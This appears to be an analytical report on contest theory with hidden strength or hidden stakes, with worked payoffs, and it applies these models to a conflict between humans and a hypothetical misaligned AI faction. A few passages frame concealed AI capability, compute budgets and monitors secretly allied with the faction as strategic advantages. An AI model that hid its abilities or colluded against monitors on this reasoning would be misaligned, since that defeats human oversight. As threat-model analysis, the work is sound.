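# Contests in which one side's strength is hidden, and what they imply for conflict with a misaligned AI faction

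## Contests, effort and what a rival can hide

In economics, a contest is a competition in which each side puts in effort or money that it can't get back, whether it wins or loses. Examples include lawsuits, wars, patent races and election campaigns. Contest theory studies how much rivals put in and who tends to win. In its simplest models, each side knows exactly how strong the other is. Real rivals often lack that knowledge. An army may not know the size of the force across the border, and people trying to keep control of advanced AI systems may not know how capable those systems are or what they are trying to achieve.

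The June 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in the US House of Representatives had all the features of a contest. One candidate was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman whose legislation on AI had angered part of the technology industry. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reported six days before the vote that Leading the Future, a political group whose funders include the president of OpenAI, had spent $7.6 million against him. Groups whose funders include the rival company Anthropic had spent more than $10 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, according to the media projections in *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat* (Strauss, 2026). So the losing side had more AI money behind it, and neither side got back what it had spent.

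*The theory of contests*, Corchón's survey of the field, breaks a contest into five parts: the contenders, the actions open to them, the prize, the cost of each action, and a rule, called the success function, that turns everyone's actions into chances of winning. In New York the contenders were the two camps of donors, the actions were mostly advertisements, and the success function was how voters responded to them.

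### Three ways to decide a winner

The most common success function makes a side's chance of winning equal to its share of the total effort. If one side puts in x and the other puts in y, the first side wins with probability

p = x / (x + y)

Contests with this rule are called lottery contests because each unit of effort works like a raffle ticket. Corchón's first example is two parties buying advertisements under this formula. If we apply it to the two sums in New York, ignoring the other candidates and all other money, the pro-Bores camp would have a chance of 10/17.6, or about 57%, so a loss by the bigger spender would not be surprising.

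According to *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (Sorokin and Matros, 2026), the economist Gordon Tullock introduced the model in 1980 with something like a court trial in mind, or "any other two-party conflict", and it has been the standard benchmark ever since. It fits a contest in which each unit of effort gives a side one independent attempt at a problem, such as an experiment in a research race, and the side with the single best result wins. Every attempt is equally likely to turn out best, so a side's chance of winning is its share of the attempts. The formula also depends only on the ratio of the two efforts, so the chances stay the same if both sides double their effort or if an analyst counts in euros instead of dollars.

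In an all-pay auction, by contrast, the larger effort always wins. Sorokin and Matros point out that this is the extreme case of Tullock's family of rules, which raise efforts x and y to a power r and give each side a chance of winning equal to its share of the total. As r grows without limit, the smaller effort's chance of winning falls to zero. If one side chose a predictable effort, its rival could win by exerting slightly more, so in equilibrium both sides randomise.

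The third form is the fixed-budget contest, in which each side has a stock of resources that is worth nothing if left unused, so each side only has to decide where to use them. That choice becomes interesting when there are several fronts to defend.

### How hard each side works when nothing is hidden

Take a lottery contest with a prize worth 1 to each side. One side, called "own" here, pays 1 for each unit of effort, and its rival pays c. This price is the unit cost, and a lower unit cost means greater ability. A rival with c = 4 is weak, since it pays four times as much for the same effort, and a rival with c = 1/4 is strong. The own side's expected payoff is its chance of winning minus what it spends:

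x / (x + y) − x

The rival's is y / (x + y) − cy. Each side should keep adding effort until the last unit raises its chance of winning by exactly what the unit costs. Differentiating the two payoffs turns that condition into two equations:

y / (x + y)² = 1 and x / (x + y)² = c

Dividing the second by the first gives x = cy, and putting that back into the first gives the solution:

- own effort: x = c / (1 + c)²
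- rival's effort: y = 1 / (1 + c)²
- own chance of winning: p = c / (1 + c)

This pair of efforts is a Nash equilibrium, so neither side could do better by changing its own effort alone. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden, 2026) gives the general formula for any number of sides with different unit costs and different prizes, and the solution above is its simplest uneven case. The figures below are this report's own calculations from the three formulas.

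| Rival's unit cost c | Own effort | Rival's effort | Own chance of winning | Own expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 (much stronger rival) | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1/2 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 1 (equal rival) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 4 (much weaker rival) | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

A side's effort is highest, at 0.25, when its rival is equally able. It falls to 0.16 whether the rival is four times as able or a quarter as able. This is because effort equals p(1 − p), where p is the side's chance of winning, and that product peaks when p is one half. A side facing a weak rival already holds most of the tickets, so another hardly improves its odds. If the rival is strong, the pool of tickets is so large that one more makes little difference.

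The same hump appears if the rival's effort is taken as given, whatever the reason for it. A side's best reply to a rival effort of y is √y − y, which rises until y reaches 0.25 and then falls, reaching zero at y = 1. Most results about hidden strength in lottery contests depend on this hump. A side that is unsure which rival it faces has to choose one effort against several possible values of y. Because the best-reply curve bends, that effort generally differs from the best reply to an average rival.

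In the solution, both sides also have the same total cost (effort times unit cost), c/(1 + c)². When c is 1/4, for example, the strong rival exerts 0.64 units of effort at a unit cost of 1/4, so its total cost is 0.16, the same as the weaker side's. An outsider who saw only the total costs could not tell which side was stronger.

Kirkegaard (2024), in *Log-Supermodular Contests*, calls a side the favourite if its chance of winning is above one half and the underdog if it is below. When the rival works a little harder, a favourite works harder too, while an underdog works less. These responses are the two slopes of the hump, and they matter if one side can move first. Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, found that a favourite able to commit to its effort in advance would choose more than in the simultaneous contest, and an underdog less.

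Kirkegaard's work suggests that the hump is fairly reliable outside the raffle formula. He studied a broad family of contests in which effort and luck together produce a performance and the better performance wins. In all of them, a side works hardest when its chance of winning is one half, provided that luck enters both sides' performance in the same way. The result can fail if one side's methods are inherently more erratic than the other's. This limits how safely it can be applied to a struggle between humans and machines, whose methods could differ a great deal.

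*Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2020) warns against the common assumption that uneven contests reduce total effort because the underdog loses heart and the favourite relaxes in response. In the table, replacing an equal rival with a much weaker one does cut total effort, from 0.50 to 0.20, but replacing it with a much stronger one raises the total to 0.80, although the own side works less. The only reliable pattern here is that a side's own effort rises and then falls as its rival gets stronger.

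Sorokin and Matros show that the share formula in lottery contests always makes the trailing side's effort less effective when the leading side works harder. In real contests the opposite can happen. If a leading firm's research leaks to its competitor, for example through imitation or staff who change jobs, the leader's extra work can make the follower's more productive. In their model of such contests, uncertainty about rivals' costs raises effort, whereas it lowers effort in the ordinary case. I would therefore treat the lottery results as a benchmark, because their direction can reverse when the leader's work also helps the follower.

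### Types, beliefs and equilibrium under uncertainty

When the rival's strength is hidden, the own side cannot use the solution above because it does not know the value of c. Game theorists handle this by listing the possible strengths of a side, each of which is called a type. Only the side itself knows its type. The other side starts from a prior belief, which assigns a probability to every type on the list.

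Ewerhart and Quartieri (2019), in *Unique equilibrium in contests with incomplete information*, describe the full sequence of such a contest. Chance first draws the state of the world, including everyone's type. Each side then learns its own type and uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, to work out what that implies about the others. It may imply nothing, but if two laboratories draw on the same published research, one that has just made a breakthrough has reason to think the other may have made it too. Finally, all sides choose their efforts at the same time.

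A Bayesian equilibrium is a plan that names an effort for every type of every side, such that no type could expect to do better by departing from it. Suppose the visible side has a unit cost of 1 and thinks it equally likely that the hidden side's unit cost is 1/4 or 4. The equilibrium then consists of three numbers: one effort x for the visible side, an effort y₁ for the strong hidden type and an effort y₂ for the weak one. The visible side chooses x to maximise

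½ · x / (x + y₁) + ½ · x / (x + y₂) − x

while each hidden type simply gives its best reply to x. The hidden side has no corresponding guess to make, since it can work out x from what everybody knows.

That last step makes the strong assumption that both sides share the same prior. This means the hidden side knows what the visible side suspects, and those suspicions are about right on average. Neither is guaranteed when the hidden side is something new.

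Given that assumption, the method at least gives a definite answer. Ewerhart and Quartieri proved that a lottery contest has exactly one equilibrium if every type has some budget and every side knows what the prize is worth to it. There may be no equilibrium if a rival might have nothing to spend. In one of their examples, a side that cares little about the prize wants to spend the smallest positive amount, which would win if its opponent has no budget. No smallest positive amount exists, so that side has no best choice and the contest has no equilibrium. Awarding the prize to the side that has money when neither side spends any restores the equilibrium.

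### What can be hidden

A rival can hide its ability, which in these models means its unit cost of effort, or it can hide the value it puts on winning. If the prize is worth v to a side and its unit cost is c, dividing its whole payoff by v gives a contest for a prize of 1 at a unit cost of c/v. A side that is twice as able therefore behaves exactly like one that values the prize twice as much, and someone who sees only its effort can't tell which explanation is right. The difference does affect what a side would accept instead of fighting, since that depends on how much the prize is worth to it.

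A rival can also conceal its budget. The New York race had a hint of this, in that an Anthropic investor had pledged another $3.5 million for Bores on top of the money already spent, and a camp's spending to date says little about how much more it could raise. Budgets and motives may also go together. Kirkegaard (2024), in *Financial Constraints and Multivariate Incomplete Information in the Mixture Model of Contests*, notes that a rival with more resources may well value the prize more, and that the lottery contest copes badly with several hidden traits at once. In the model he built to handle them, tying budgets more closely to motives raises the performance to expect from a rival, because a big effort takes both the will and the means. (Best replies in that model have no hump, incidentally. Each side always eases off when it expects more from a rival.)

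The number of rivals also affects how hard each side fights. By Corchón's formula, n equal sides with a unit cost of 1 each exert an effort of (n − 1)/n², so adding a third equal contender to a two-sided contest lowers individual effort from 0.25 to 0.22 and each side's chance of winning from a half to a third. Díaz-García and colleagues show that the weakest of three sides gives up entirely once its unit cost, relative to its prize, is at least the sum of the other two's, which never happens with only two sides. Ewerhart and Quartieri's framework can represent an unknown number of rivals by giving a possible rival a type with a budget of zero, which is equivalent to that rival being absent.

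The last item is which side an actor is on. The standard set-up leaves this out because every player in it works for itself. Suppose two equal sides each put in 0.25, but 0.05 of one side's effort comes from members who secretly favour the other. If those members merely idle, their nominal side's chance of winning falls from 0.50 to 0.44. If they work for the enemy, it falls to 0.40, because their effort is also added to the enemy's total.

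All of these have counterparts in a conflict between a misaligned faction, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, and an aligned side made up of the humans and AI systems opposed to it. The prize might be control over computing resources, or over how later AI systems turn out. Suppose the faction can conceal much about itself while the aligned side's strength is largely public, an assumption that needs testing against evidence on what AI systems and companies really hide. Capability corresponds to ability, since a more capable system gets more done with the same resources and so has a lower unit cost. The faction's goals determine how much it values winning. Its compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems, is a budget, at least where the faction has no use for it outside the conflict. Allegiance is which side a system is on, and a system that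 the aligned side has set to monitor others might itself belong to the faction. The number of rivals is harder to determine, because many copies of one model could act as a single rival with a large budget or as several rivals with different aims.

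## When only one side's ability is hidden

Someone who claims compensation after a car accident knows how serious the injury is, but the insurance company doesn't. A serious injury is easier to prove, so the company faces a rival whose ability it can't see. *Who Gains from Information Asymmetry?* (Epstein and Mealem, 2013) uses this example to introduce a contest in which only one side's ability is hidden. *Competitive balance* (Clark and Kundu, 2021) applies the same model to newcomers who challenge incumbents, such as an outside candidate competing with an insider for a job.

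The model is the lottery contest described earlier, with a prize of 1. The visible side's unit cost of effort is 1 and the hidden side's is c. Here c can take any set of values, and both sides know the probability of each. The visible side can't observe c, so it chooses a single effort, x, for all possible values.

### Solving for both efforts

It is easiest to start with the hidden side. A type with unit cost c simply gives its best reply to x, which is the effort y that satisfies

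x / (x + y)² = c, so x + y = √(x/c) and y = √(x/c) − x

For the visible side, one more unit of effort raises its chance against a given type by y / (x + y)². Its own unit cost is 1, so it should stop when the average of that expression over all the types equals 1. Putting in the hidden side's reply turns the expression into √(c/x) − c. Writing E for an average weighted by the probabilities of the types, the visible side's condition becomes

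E√c / √x − E c = 1, so x = (E√c)² / (1 + E c)²

If c has only one possible value, this is the familiar c / (1 + c)² of the contest with no secrets. Three more formulas follow by substitution:

- the visible side's chance of beating a type with unit cost c is √(cx)
- that type's expected payoff is (1 − √(cx))²
- the visible side's expected payoff is x · E c

*Information Disclosure in Contests* (2014) gives the same solution in terms of hidden prize values, for any number of types, including a continuous range. The hidden side's total cost, averaged over its types, is x, so the two sides' costs are equal on average, as they are in the contest without secrets.

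### When the weakest type gives up

The solution assumes that every type competes. If the other side exerts effort x, a hidden type's first bit of effort raises its chance of winning at a rate of 1/x per unit. A type whose unit cost of effort is 1/x or more therefore does best to exert no effort.

In a two-sided lottery contest with public abilities, a weak side never drops out, because its rival knows it is weak and spends little enough that competing is still worthwhile. When only one side's ability is hidden, the other side can't tell which type it faces, so it may spend more than it would against a rival it knew to be weak. That can be enough to make a weak type drop out.

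Suppose there are two types, a strong one with unit cost s and probability p, and a weak one with unit cost w. The weak type gives up if

p · √s · (√w − √s) ≥ 1

The hidden side's weaker type gives up when it is much weaker than the other type and the other type is likely enough. Epstein and Mealem show that this can happen only if the product of the two types' unit costs is above 1, so the hidden side is, roughly speaking, the weaker one overall. *Information Disclosure in Contests* gives a simpler test that works for any number of types: all of them compete if the highest unit cost exceeds the lowest by no more than 1. *Activity and inactivity in a rent-seeking contest with private information* (Schoonbeek and Winkel, 2006) gives exact conditions for a contest between one privately informed player and several visible ones.

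Once the weak type drops out, the visible side's effort becomes p²s / (1 + ps)². The weak type's unit cost no longer appears in the formula, so making that type even weaker doesn't change the visible side's effort.

### A hidden underdog

Suppose the hidden side's unit cost is equally likely to be 2 or 8. Both types are weaker than the visible side. The average of √2 and √8 is 2.121, whose square is 4.5, and the average unit cost is 5. The visible side's effort is therefore 4.5/36, or 0.125. The table is an original calculation from the formulas above, as are the other worked figures in this section unless a source is named.

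| Hidden side's unit cost | Visible side's effort, type public | Visible side's effort, type hidden | Type's chance of winning, public → hidden | Type's payoff, public → hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (stronger type) | 0.222 | 0.125 | 33% → 50% | 0.111 → 0.250 |
| 8 (weaker type) | 0.099 | 0.125 | 11% → 0% | 0.012 → 0 |

The stronger type benefits a lot from secrecy. It is half as able as the visible side, yet it now exerts the same effort, 0.125, and wins half the time. The visible side would have exerted 0.222 if it had known its rival's ability, but it held back because the rival might have been much weaker. *Asymmetric information contests* (1998), by the economists Terrance Hurley and Jason Shogren, makes the related point that players who value the prize relatively little can win more often when information about prize values is asymmetric.

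The weaker type gives up because its unit cost of 8 is exactly 1/0.125, the point at which competing stops being worthwhile. It would have preferred the visible side to know how weak it was, because the visible side would then have made less effort and left it a small chance of winning.

The visible side's average payoff rises slightly, from 0.617 to 0.625, but its average chance of winning falls from 77.8% to 75%.

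### Why the payoff and the chance of winning part

The visible side's payoff is its chance of winning minus its effort. When its opponent's ability is hidden, its average effort falls from 0.160 to 0.125. This saves it 3.5% of the prize's value, but it loses 2.8% through a lower chance of winning, so its payoff rises slightly.

All of that gain comes from contests against the weaker type, where the visible side's payoff rises from 0.790 to 0.875 because a slightly larger effort makes its victory certain. Against the stronger type, its payoff falls from 0.444 to 0.375.

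Denter and Sisak (2010), in *Where Ignorance is Bliss, ’tis Folly to be Wise*, found a more general version of this effect. They studied a rival that places either a low or a high value on the prize, with the visible side's value in between. If the two types of rival are equally likely, a visible side whose value is above the geometric mean of the rival's two possible values (the square root of their product) earns more by not knowing which type it faces, while one whose value is below it earns more by finding out. The result carries over to ability, which affects behaviour in the same way as value. The same pattern holds in the example above, even though the visible side there is stronger than both types of rival.

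I wouldn't take much comfort from this if losing would be a catastrophe. In principle, the value of the prize includes any disaster that winning would avert, so a side that stands to lose everything should place enormous value on each percentage point of its chance of winning. But then 3.5% of the prize represents an enormous amount of effort, and the visible side may not have that much to save. If its resources are limited and it has no good use for them after a defeat, the fixed-budget contest is a better model and the saving disappears.

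The other problem is that the side making the decision may not bear all of the loss. A government or company might choose its effort x according to its own stakes, even though defeat would also harm many people outside it. In this example, hidden ability leaves society worse off if victory is worth more than about 1.28 times as much to society as to the side choosing x, which isn't a high threshold. When the stakes are very high, it therefore makes sense to look at the chance of losing separately from the payoff. Hidden ability raises that chance from 22.2% to 25% here.

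The chance of losing can rise by a larger proportion when a dangerous rival is possible but unlikely. Denter and Sisak point out that a strong visible side may badly underinvest in this case. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the hidden side's unit cost is 100, which would make it almost harmless, and a 5% chance that it is 1, which would make it the visible side's equal. The visible side then exerts an effort of only about 0.01, compared with 0.25 against a rival it knew to be its equal.

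If the rival turns out to be equal, it wins about 90% of the time instead of 50%. The visible side's overall chance of losing rises by nearly half, from 3.4% to 5.0%, and almost nine-tenths of that risk comes from the type it considered unlikely. This time its average payoff also falls, but only from 0.944 to 0.940.

### A hidden favourite

Now suppose the hidden side's unit cost is 1 or 1/9, again with equal probability, so it is either as able as the visible side or nine times as able. The average square root of the unit cost is 2/3 and the average unit cost is 5/9. The visible side's effort is therefore 9/49, or about 0.184, and both types of the hidden side compete.

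| Hidden side's unit cost | Visible side's effort, type public | Visible side's effort, type hidden | Type's chance of winning, public → hidden | Type's payoff, public → hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal type) | 0.250 | 0.184 | 50% → 57% | 0.250 → 0.327 |
| 1/9 (stronger type) | 0.090 | 0.184 | 90% → 86% | 0.810 → 0.735 |

This time secrecy hurts the stronger type. The visible side would put in very little effort if it knew that its rival was nine times as able, but without that knowledge it keeps fighting in the hope that the rival is only its equal. The stronger type raises its effort from 0.81 to 1.10 in response, yet still wins less often than it would if its strength were known. The equal type gains because the visible side puts in less effort in case its rival is the stronger type.

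The visible side does worse on every measure. On average, its effort rises from 0.170 to 0.184, its chance of winning falls from 30% to 28.6%, and its payoff falls from 0.130 to 0.102.

So the visible side wins less often in both examples, whether it is stronger or weaker than its rival. This is true in general as long as every type competes. With a hidden type, the visible side's average chance of winning is (E√c)² / (1 + E c). With a public type, it is the average of c / (1 + c). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about averages of products, says that

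(E√c)² ≤ E[c / (1 + c)] · (1 + E c)

Dividing both sides by 1 + E c shows that, in this model, the visible side's average chance of winning is never higher when the other side's type is hidden. The chance is the same only if the visible side would have chosen the same effort against every type had it known which one it faced. The other side's secrecy may still save the visible side money.

### Which types gain from being hidden

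Epstein and Mealem found a simple rule for two types, based on the product of the hidden side's two possible abilities. Ability here is 1/c, and the visible side's ability is 1. If the product is below 1, the stronger type gains from being hidden and the weaker one loses. If it is above 1, the reverse holds. The product is 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16 in the underdog example and 1 × 9 = 9 in the favourite example.

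The probabilities don't appear in this rule because they only affect where the visible side's effort, x, falls between the two efforts it would choose if it knew which type it faced. √x is a weighted average of the square roots of those two efforts, with each type's weight proportional to its probability times (1 + c).

A hidden type cares only about the visible side's spending, x, and always prefers it to be smaller. It therefore gains from secrecy if the visible side, knowing which type it faced, would spend more against it than against the other type. Against a known type of ability c, the visible side spends c / (1 + c)², so which type draws more spending depends on whether the product of the two types' abilities is above or below 1. If the product is exactly 1, as with abilities of 4 and 1/4, the visible side spends 0.16 against either type and secrecy changes nothing.

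The probabilities do determine how much each type gains or loses. In the underdog example, the stronger type gains most when the visible side least expects it. As the visible side becomes more certain that it faces the weaker type, its effort falls towards 0.099 and the stronger type's payoff rises towards 0.309, compared with 0.111 if that type's strength were public.

The same reasoning applies to any number of types. Because a side works hardest against a rival it knows to be its equal, hiding helps types close to the visible side in ability and hurts those much stronger or weaker. In the underdog example, any type with a unit cost between about 0.17 and 5.8 would gain from facing an effort of 0.125 instead of the effort the visible side would make if it knew that type. Epstein and Mealem prove that a type exactly as able as the visible side gains from hiding, whatever the other possible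 types are.

The hidden side may have to choose between secrecy and disclosure before it learns its own type. For example, a company may have to decide whether its research results will be public before it knows whether its methods will work. If the product of the possible abilities is below 1, the hidden side prefers secrecy, whatever their probabilities. In the underdog example, secrecy doubles its average payoff from 0.062 to 0.125, because the stronger type gains far more than the weaker type loses.

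If the product is above 1 but no more than 4, the side with the hidden ability prefers to have it known. Above 4, its preference depends on how far apart the two possible abilities are, and for any given product a wide enough gap makes openness better. In the favourite example the two options are almost tied, at 0.5306 with secrecy and 0.5300 without it. Epstein and Mealem give another case, with equally likely abilities of 100 and 0.5, in which secrecy raises the average payoff from 0.546 to 0.572. These preferences apply when the side chooses a policy before learning its ability. A side that already knows its ability may prefer something different.

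### What greater risk does to the visible side's effort

Hurley and Shogren (1998), in *Effort levels in a Cournot Nash contest with asymmetric information*, studied a contest in which one player doesn't know how much its opponent values the prize. They found that the uninformed player's effort falls as the risk it faces rises, which lowers its average odds of success. Clark and Kundu describe effort in that model as a risky input. The visible side commits its effort in advance without knowing how much it will achieve. In the underdog example, an effort of 0.125 guarantees victory over one type of opponent but gives only even odds against the other.

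The formula for x shows when to expect this result. The square of an average equals the average of the squares minus the variance, so

x = (E c − Var(√c)) / (1 + E c)²

where Var(√c) is the variance of √c, a measure of how spread out the possible costs are. If the average unit cost stays the same and every type competes, more spread means less effort. Against a rival with a known unit cost of 5, the visible side would exert 0.139 and win 83% of the time. When the cost is 2 or 8 instead, the average is still 5, but effort falls to 0.125 and the chance of winning to 75%.

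The comparison here replaces a rival of unknown cost with one known to have the average cost. Epstein and Mealem instead ask what would happen if the visible side learned which type it faced. In the favourite example, the visible side exerts effort of 0.184, which is less than the 0.230 it would exert against a rival known to have the average cost, but more than the 0.170 it would exert on average if it could identify each type. Whether uncertainty raises or lowers effort can therefore depend on which comparison is used.

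Both conditions on the result matter. If the weakest type has already given up, more risk can raise the visible side's effort. For example, when the hidden side's cost is equally likely to be 4 or 20, the visible side's effort is 0.111. Spreading the costs to 3 and 21 keeps the average at 12 but raises that effort to 0.120, because the weaker type doesn't compete in either case and the type that does has become stronger.

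The effect of hiding one side's strength also depends on whether average value or average cost is held fixed. In Hurley and Shogren's model, the hidden trait is the value a side places on the prize, and a value of v corresponds to a unit cost of 1/v. Against a rival known to value the prize at 4, the visible side exerts 0.160 and wins 20% of the time. If the rival's value is instead 2 or 6 with equal probability, the average value is still 4, but the visible side's effort rises to 0.175 and its chance of winning to 23%. The equivalent unit costs are 1/2 and 1/6, which average 1/3 instead of 1/4, so the rival is weaker on average in terms of cost. When the hidden side is weak on average, spreading out its possible values can lower the visible side's effort. Replacing a known value of 0.5 with an even chance of 0.25 or 0.75 reduces that effort from 0.222 to 0.185.

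The success function also matters. Denter and Sisak found that in an all-pay auction, the visible side's benefit from remaining ignorant disappears, and the hidden side never gains from revealing its strength. The success function also matters in Sorokin and Matros's contests, where the leader's work helps the follower, but both sides' costs are hidden in those contests.

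## Hidden stakes, and contests in which both sides are in the dark

Suppose two companies are fighting over the rights to a new drug, which is worth a lot to both if it works, and only one has seen the unpublished trial results. The other may know exactly how able its rival is, but it doesn't know how much either company stands to win. This differs from hidden ability and from a private valuation because the hidden information is about both sides' stakes.

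The worked figures in this section are original calculations unless a source is named.

### When only one side knows what the prize is worth

Suppose both sides in a lottery contest have a unit cost of 1 and the prize is worth V to whoever wins. The informed side sees V before choosing its effort y. The uninformed side knows only the probabilities of the possible values and chooses a single effort x. E again stands for a probability-weighted average.

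The informed side's best reply to x is √(Vx) − x, or zero if V is below x. For the uninformed side, another unit of effort is worth V · y / (x + y)². The informed side's reply makes (x + y)² equal to Vx, so this simplifies to y/x. The uninformed side should stop when the average of y/x equals its unit cost of 1, which means that the two sides exert the same effort on average. Substituting the reply for y gives

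√x · E√V − x = x, so x = (E√V)² / 4

Einy, Haimanko and colleagues (2013), in *Tullock Contests with Asymmetric Information*, proved that this is the only equilibrium. The formula holds as long as the informed side doesn't want to drop out when V is at its lowest, which requires the lowest √V to be at least half of E√V.

If V is equally likely to be 1 or 9, the average of √V is 2 and the uninformed side's effort is 1.

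| Value of the prize | Uninformed side's effort | Informed side's effort | Uninformed side's chance of winning | Uninformed side's payoff | Informed side's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 2 | 33% | 2 | 4 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 67% | 1 | 2 |

So the uninformed side wins two thirds of the time and earns half as much. (A value of 1 is the borderline case, in which the informed side is just indifferent to making a first bit of effort.)

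Wärneryd (2000), in *Information in Conflicts*, showed that the uninformed side is always more likely to win this kind of contest. Both sides exert the same effort on average, but the informed side tries harder when the prize is more valuable, while the uninformed side's effort is the same whatever the prize is worth. Because effort has diminishing returns, spreading it evenly wins more contests per unit of effort. The uninformed side's average chance of winning is ½ · E√V · E(1/√V), and the product of those two averages is never below 1.

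However, the uninformed side tends to win when the prize is worth less. With V at 1 or 9, its expected share of the prize is 2 out of an average of 5. The gap between how often it wins and how much value it collects gets much wider if a valuable prize is rare. Suppose V is 100 with a probability of 10% and 1 otherwise. The uninformed side then wins 86% of the time, but only about 10% of the time when the prize is worth 100, and it collects a sixth of the total value. A high win rate is therefore weak evidence that an uninformed side is doing as well as its opponent.

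Effort is also lower when only one side knows the prize's value, V. In the example, each side then exerts 1 on average. If both knew V, each would exert V/4, which averages 1.25, and if neither knew it, each would exert a quarter of the average value, which is also 1.25. Compared with either of those cases, the informed side's average payoff rises from 1.25 to 2 and the uninformed side's falls from 1.25 to 1.

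In the earlier model, where only one side's ability was hidden, the uninformed side won less often than it would have if both sides had known that ability, provided every type competed. In the common-value model, the uninformed side wins more often than it would if both sides knew the prize's value. Whether secrecy makes the uninformed side more or less likely to win therefore depends on what is secret. The earlier model seems to me closer in most respects to a conflict between humans and a misaligned AI faction, since the two would probably want different things from winning. The common-value model fits better where they are fighting over something equally useful to both, such as a data centre whose real capacity only one of them knows.

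*Information in Tullock Contests* (Aiche, Einy and colleagues, 2017) tests how general these results are. If the cost of effort rises more than proportionally, for example as the square of effort, the two sides still have the same average cost, but the informed side exerts less effort on average because varying its effort costs more than exerting the same average effort steadily. The paper also finds, with some qualifications, that a better-informed side earns at least as much as a worse-informed one, however many others take part.

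The informed side's lower chance of winning can reverse in contests with more sides. Suppose nine uninformed sides and one informed side compete for a prize that is equally likely to be worth 1 or almost nothing. The informed side stays out when the prize is worth almost nothing, yet it wins 26% of all contests, compared with about 8% for each of the others. The uninformed sides hold each other's efforts down, so the informed side can win more than half of the valuable prizes.

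The result is different again in the all-pay auction, where the larger effort always wins. Wärneryd (2013) proved in *Common-value contests with asymmetric information* that the informed and uninformed sides win equally often in this case. With V at 1 or 9, the informed side picks an effort at random between 0 and 0.5 when the prize is 1, and between 0.5 and 5 when it is 9. The uninformed side randomises over the whole range so that, over many contests, its efforts have the same distribution as its rival's. Each side's effort averages 1.5.

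But the uninformed side beats its rival 75% of the time when the prize is poor and only 25% of the time when it is rich, and its average payoff is zero. The informed side earns 2, the same as in the lottery contest. Removing luck from the contest therefore eliminates the uninformed side's whole profit. Total effort is 3, compared with 2 in the lottery contest, but Einy and colleagues show that either contest can produce more effort, depending on the distribution of V.

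### When each side knows only its own strength

In many conflicts neither side knows the other's strength. Lottery contests of this kind are harder to solve because each side's effort depends on a guess about a rival who is also guessing.

Wasser (2010) reports in *Rent-seeking Contests under Symmetric and Asymmetric Information* that Malueg and Yates (2004) found an exact solution for two sides with two possible types each, under a convenient assumption about the probabilities. Fey (2008) proved that a symmetric equilibrium exists when two sides' types are drawn evenly from a range, and Ryvkin (2010) studied private costs with more than two sides. Wasser proved that an equilibrium exists for a wider set of cost distributions, using a success function that adds a small fixed amount to everyone's effort, and gave a condition under which the equilibrium is unique.

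The general uniqueness theorem of Ewerhart and Quartieri covers these situations when there are finitely many types, including when the sides' strengths are correlated. They also showed that the equilibrium remains unique if sides are allowed to randomise. A side in a lottery contest with hidden strengths therefore has no need to randomise, unlike a side in an all-pay auction with publicly known strengths.

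The contest has a simple exact solution when each side is equally likely to be strong, with a unit cost of 1, or weak, with a unit cost of 4. When strengths are public, a side that wins with probability p spends p(1 − p). When they are private, it spends the average of p(1 − p) over the rivals it might face. Against its own type, p is one half, so p(1 − p) is 0.25. Against the other type, p(1 − p) is the same for both sides, because one side's p is the other's 1 − p. Strong and weak sides therefore spend the same amount. With equal spending, a strong side buys four times as much effort as a weak one and beats it 80% of the time, which makes p(1 − p) equal to 0.16. Each type spends the average of 0.25 and 0.16, or 0.205.

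When both sides' strengths are hidden, these results match the averages when strengths are public. Each type makes the same average effort and has the same chance of winning against either kind of rival.

The cancellation depends on the even odds. The table shows what happens when strong sides are rarer or more common. Its last column covers a third case, where neither side knows its own costs.

| Probability that a side is strong | Average effort, strengths public → private | Weak side's chance against a strong one, public → private | Average effort if nobody knows any cost |
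|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.082 → 0.086 | 20% → 23% | 0.074 |
| 50% | 0.128 → 0.128 | 20% → 20% | 0.100 |
| 80% | 0.195 → 0.187 | 20% → 14% | 0.156 |

Each side prepares for the rival it expects. If strong sides are rare, a weak side expects to meet another weak one and works harder than it would against a known strong rival. If it then meets a strong one, its chance of winning is higher than usual. If strong sides are common, a weak side expects to be outclassed and holds back, while a strong side expects to meet an equal and works hard, so the weak side's chance of beating a strong one falls to 14%.

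Wasser proved that expected total effort is lowest when nobody knows any cost, provided all sides have the same average cost. The last column fits that result. He found no general ranking of public and private strengths by effort, and the middle of the table shows why we shouldn't expect one. Private strengths can raise effort, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending only on how common strong sides are.

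The result of Sorokin and Matros mentioned earlier seems to offer a cleaner rule: uncertainty lowers effort if the leader's extra work makes the follower's less productive, which they call "suppression", and raises it in the opposite case, "empowerment". A simple version of their success function gives the side with effort x a chance of winning equal to

½ + (x − y)(1 − (x + y) + axy)

where a positive a means suppression and a negative a means empowerment. In their main solution, average effort depends on the costs only through their mean and variance, so uncertainty matters only through the variance.

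For example, suppose both sides' unit costs change from a known 0.5 to private values that are equally likely to be about 0.15 or 0.85. Average effort falls from 0.293 to 0.254 if a is 1, but rises from 0.225 to 0.233 if a is −1. Sorokin and Matros attribute the difference to how much falling behind hurts a side. Under suppression, a trailing side's effort is worth less, so the risk of trailing discourages both sides, and more variance increases that risk.

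This rule does not carry over unchanged to lottery contests, even though they count as suppressive. If both sides in a lottery contest have a known unit cost of 2.5, each exerts 0.100. If their costs are privately 1 or 4 with equal probability, the average cost is the same, but they exert 0.128 on average, so more variance raises effort. This happens because a low cost raises effort more than an equally unusual high cost lowers it. That effect is missing from Sorokin and Matros's main solution, where effort falls in a straight line as cost rises. If the hidden trait is the value of the prize, more variance instead lowers effort in a lottery contest. With a unit cost of 1, two sides known to value the prize at 2.5 each exert 0.625, but if the values are privately 1 or 4, average effort falls to 0.513.

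I would trust the broader lesson of their paper, that the direction can depend on the success function, more than its exact dividing line.

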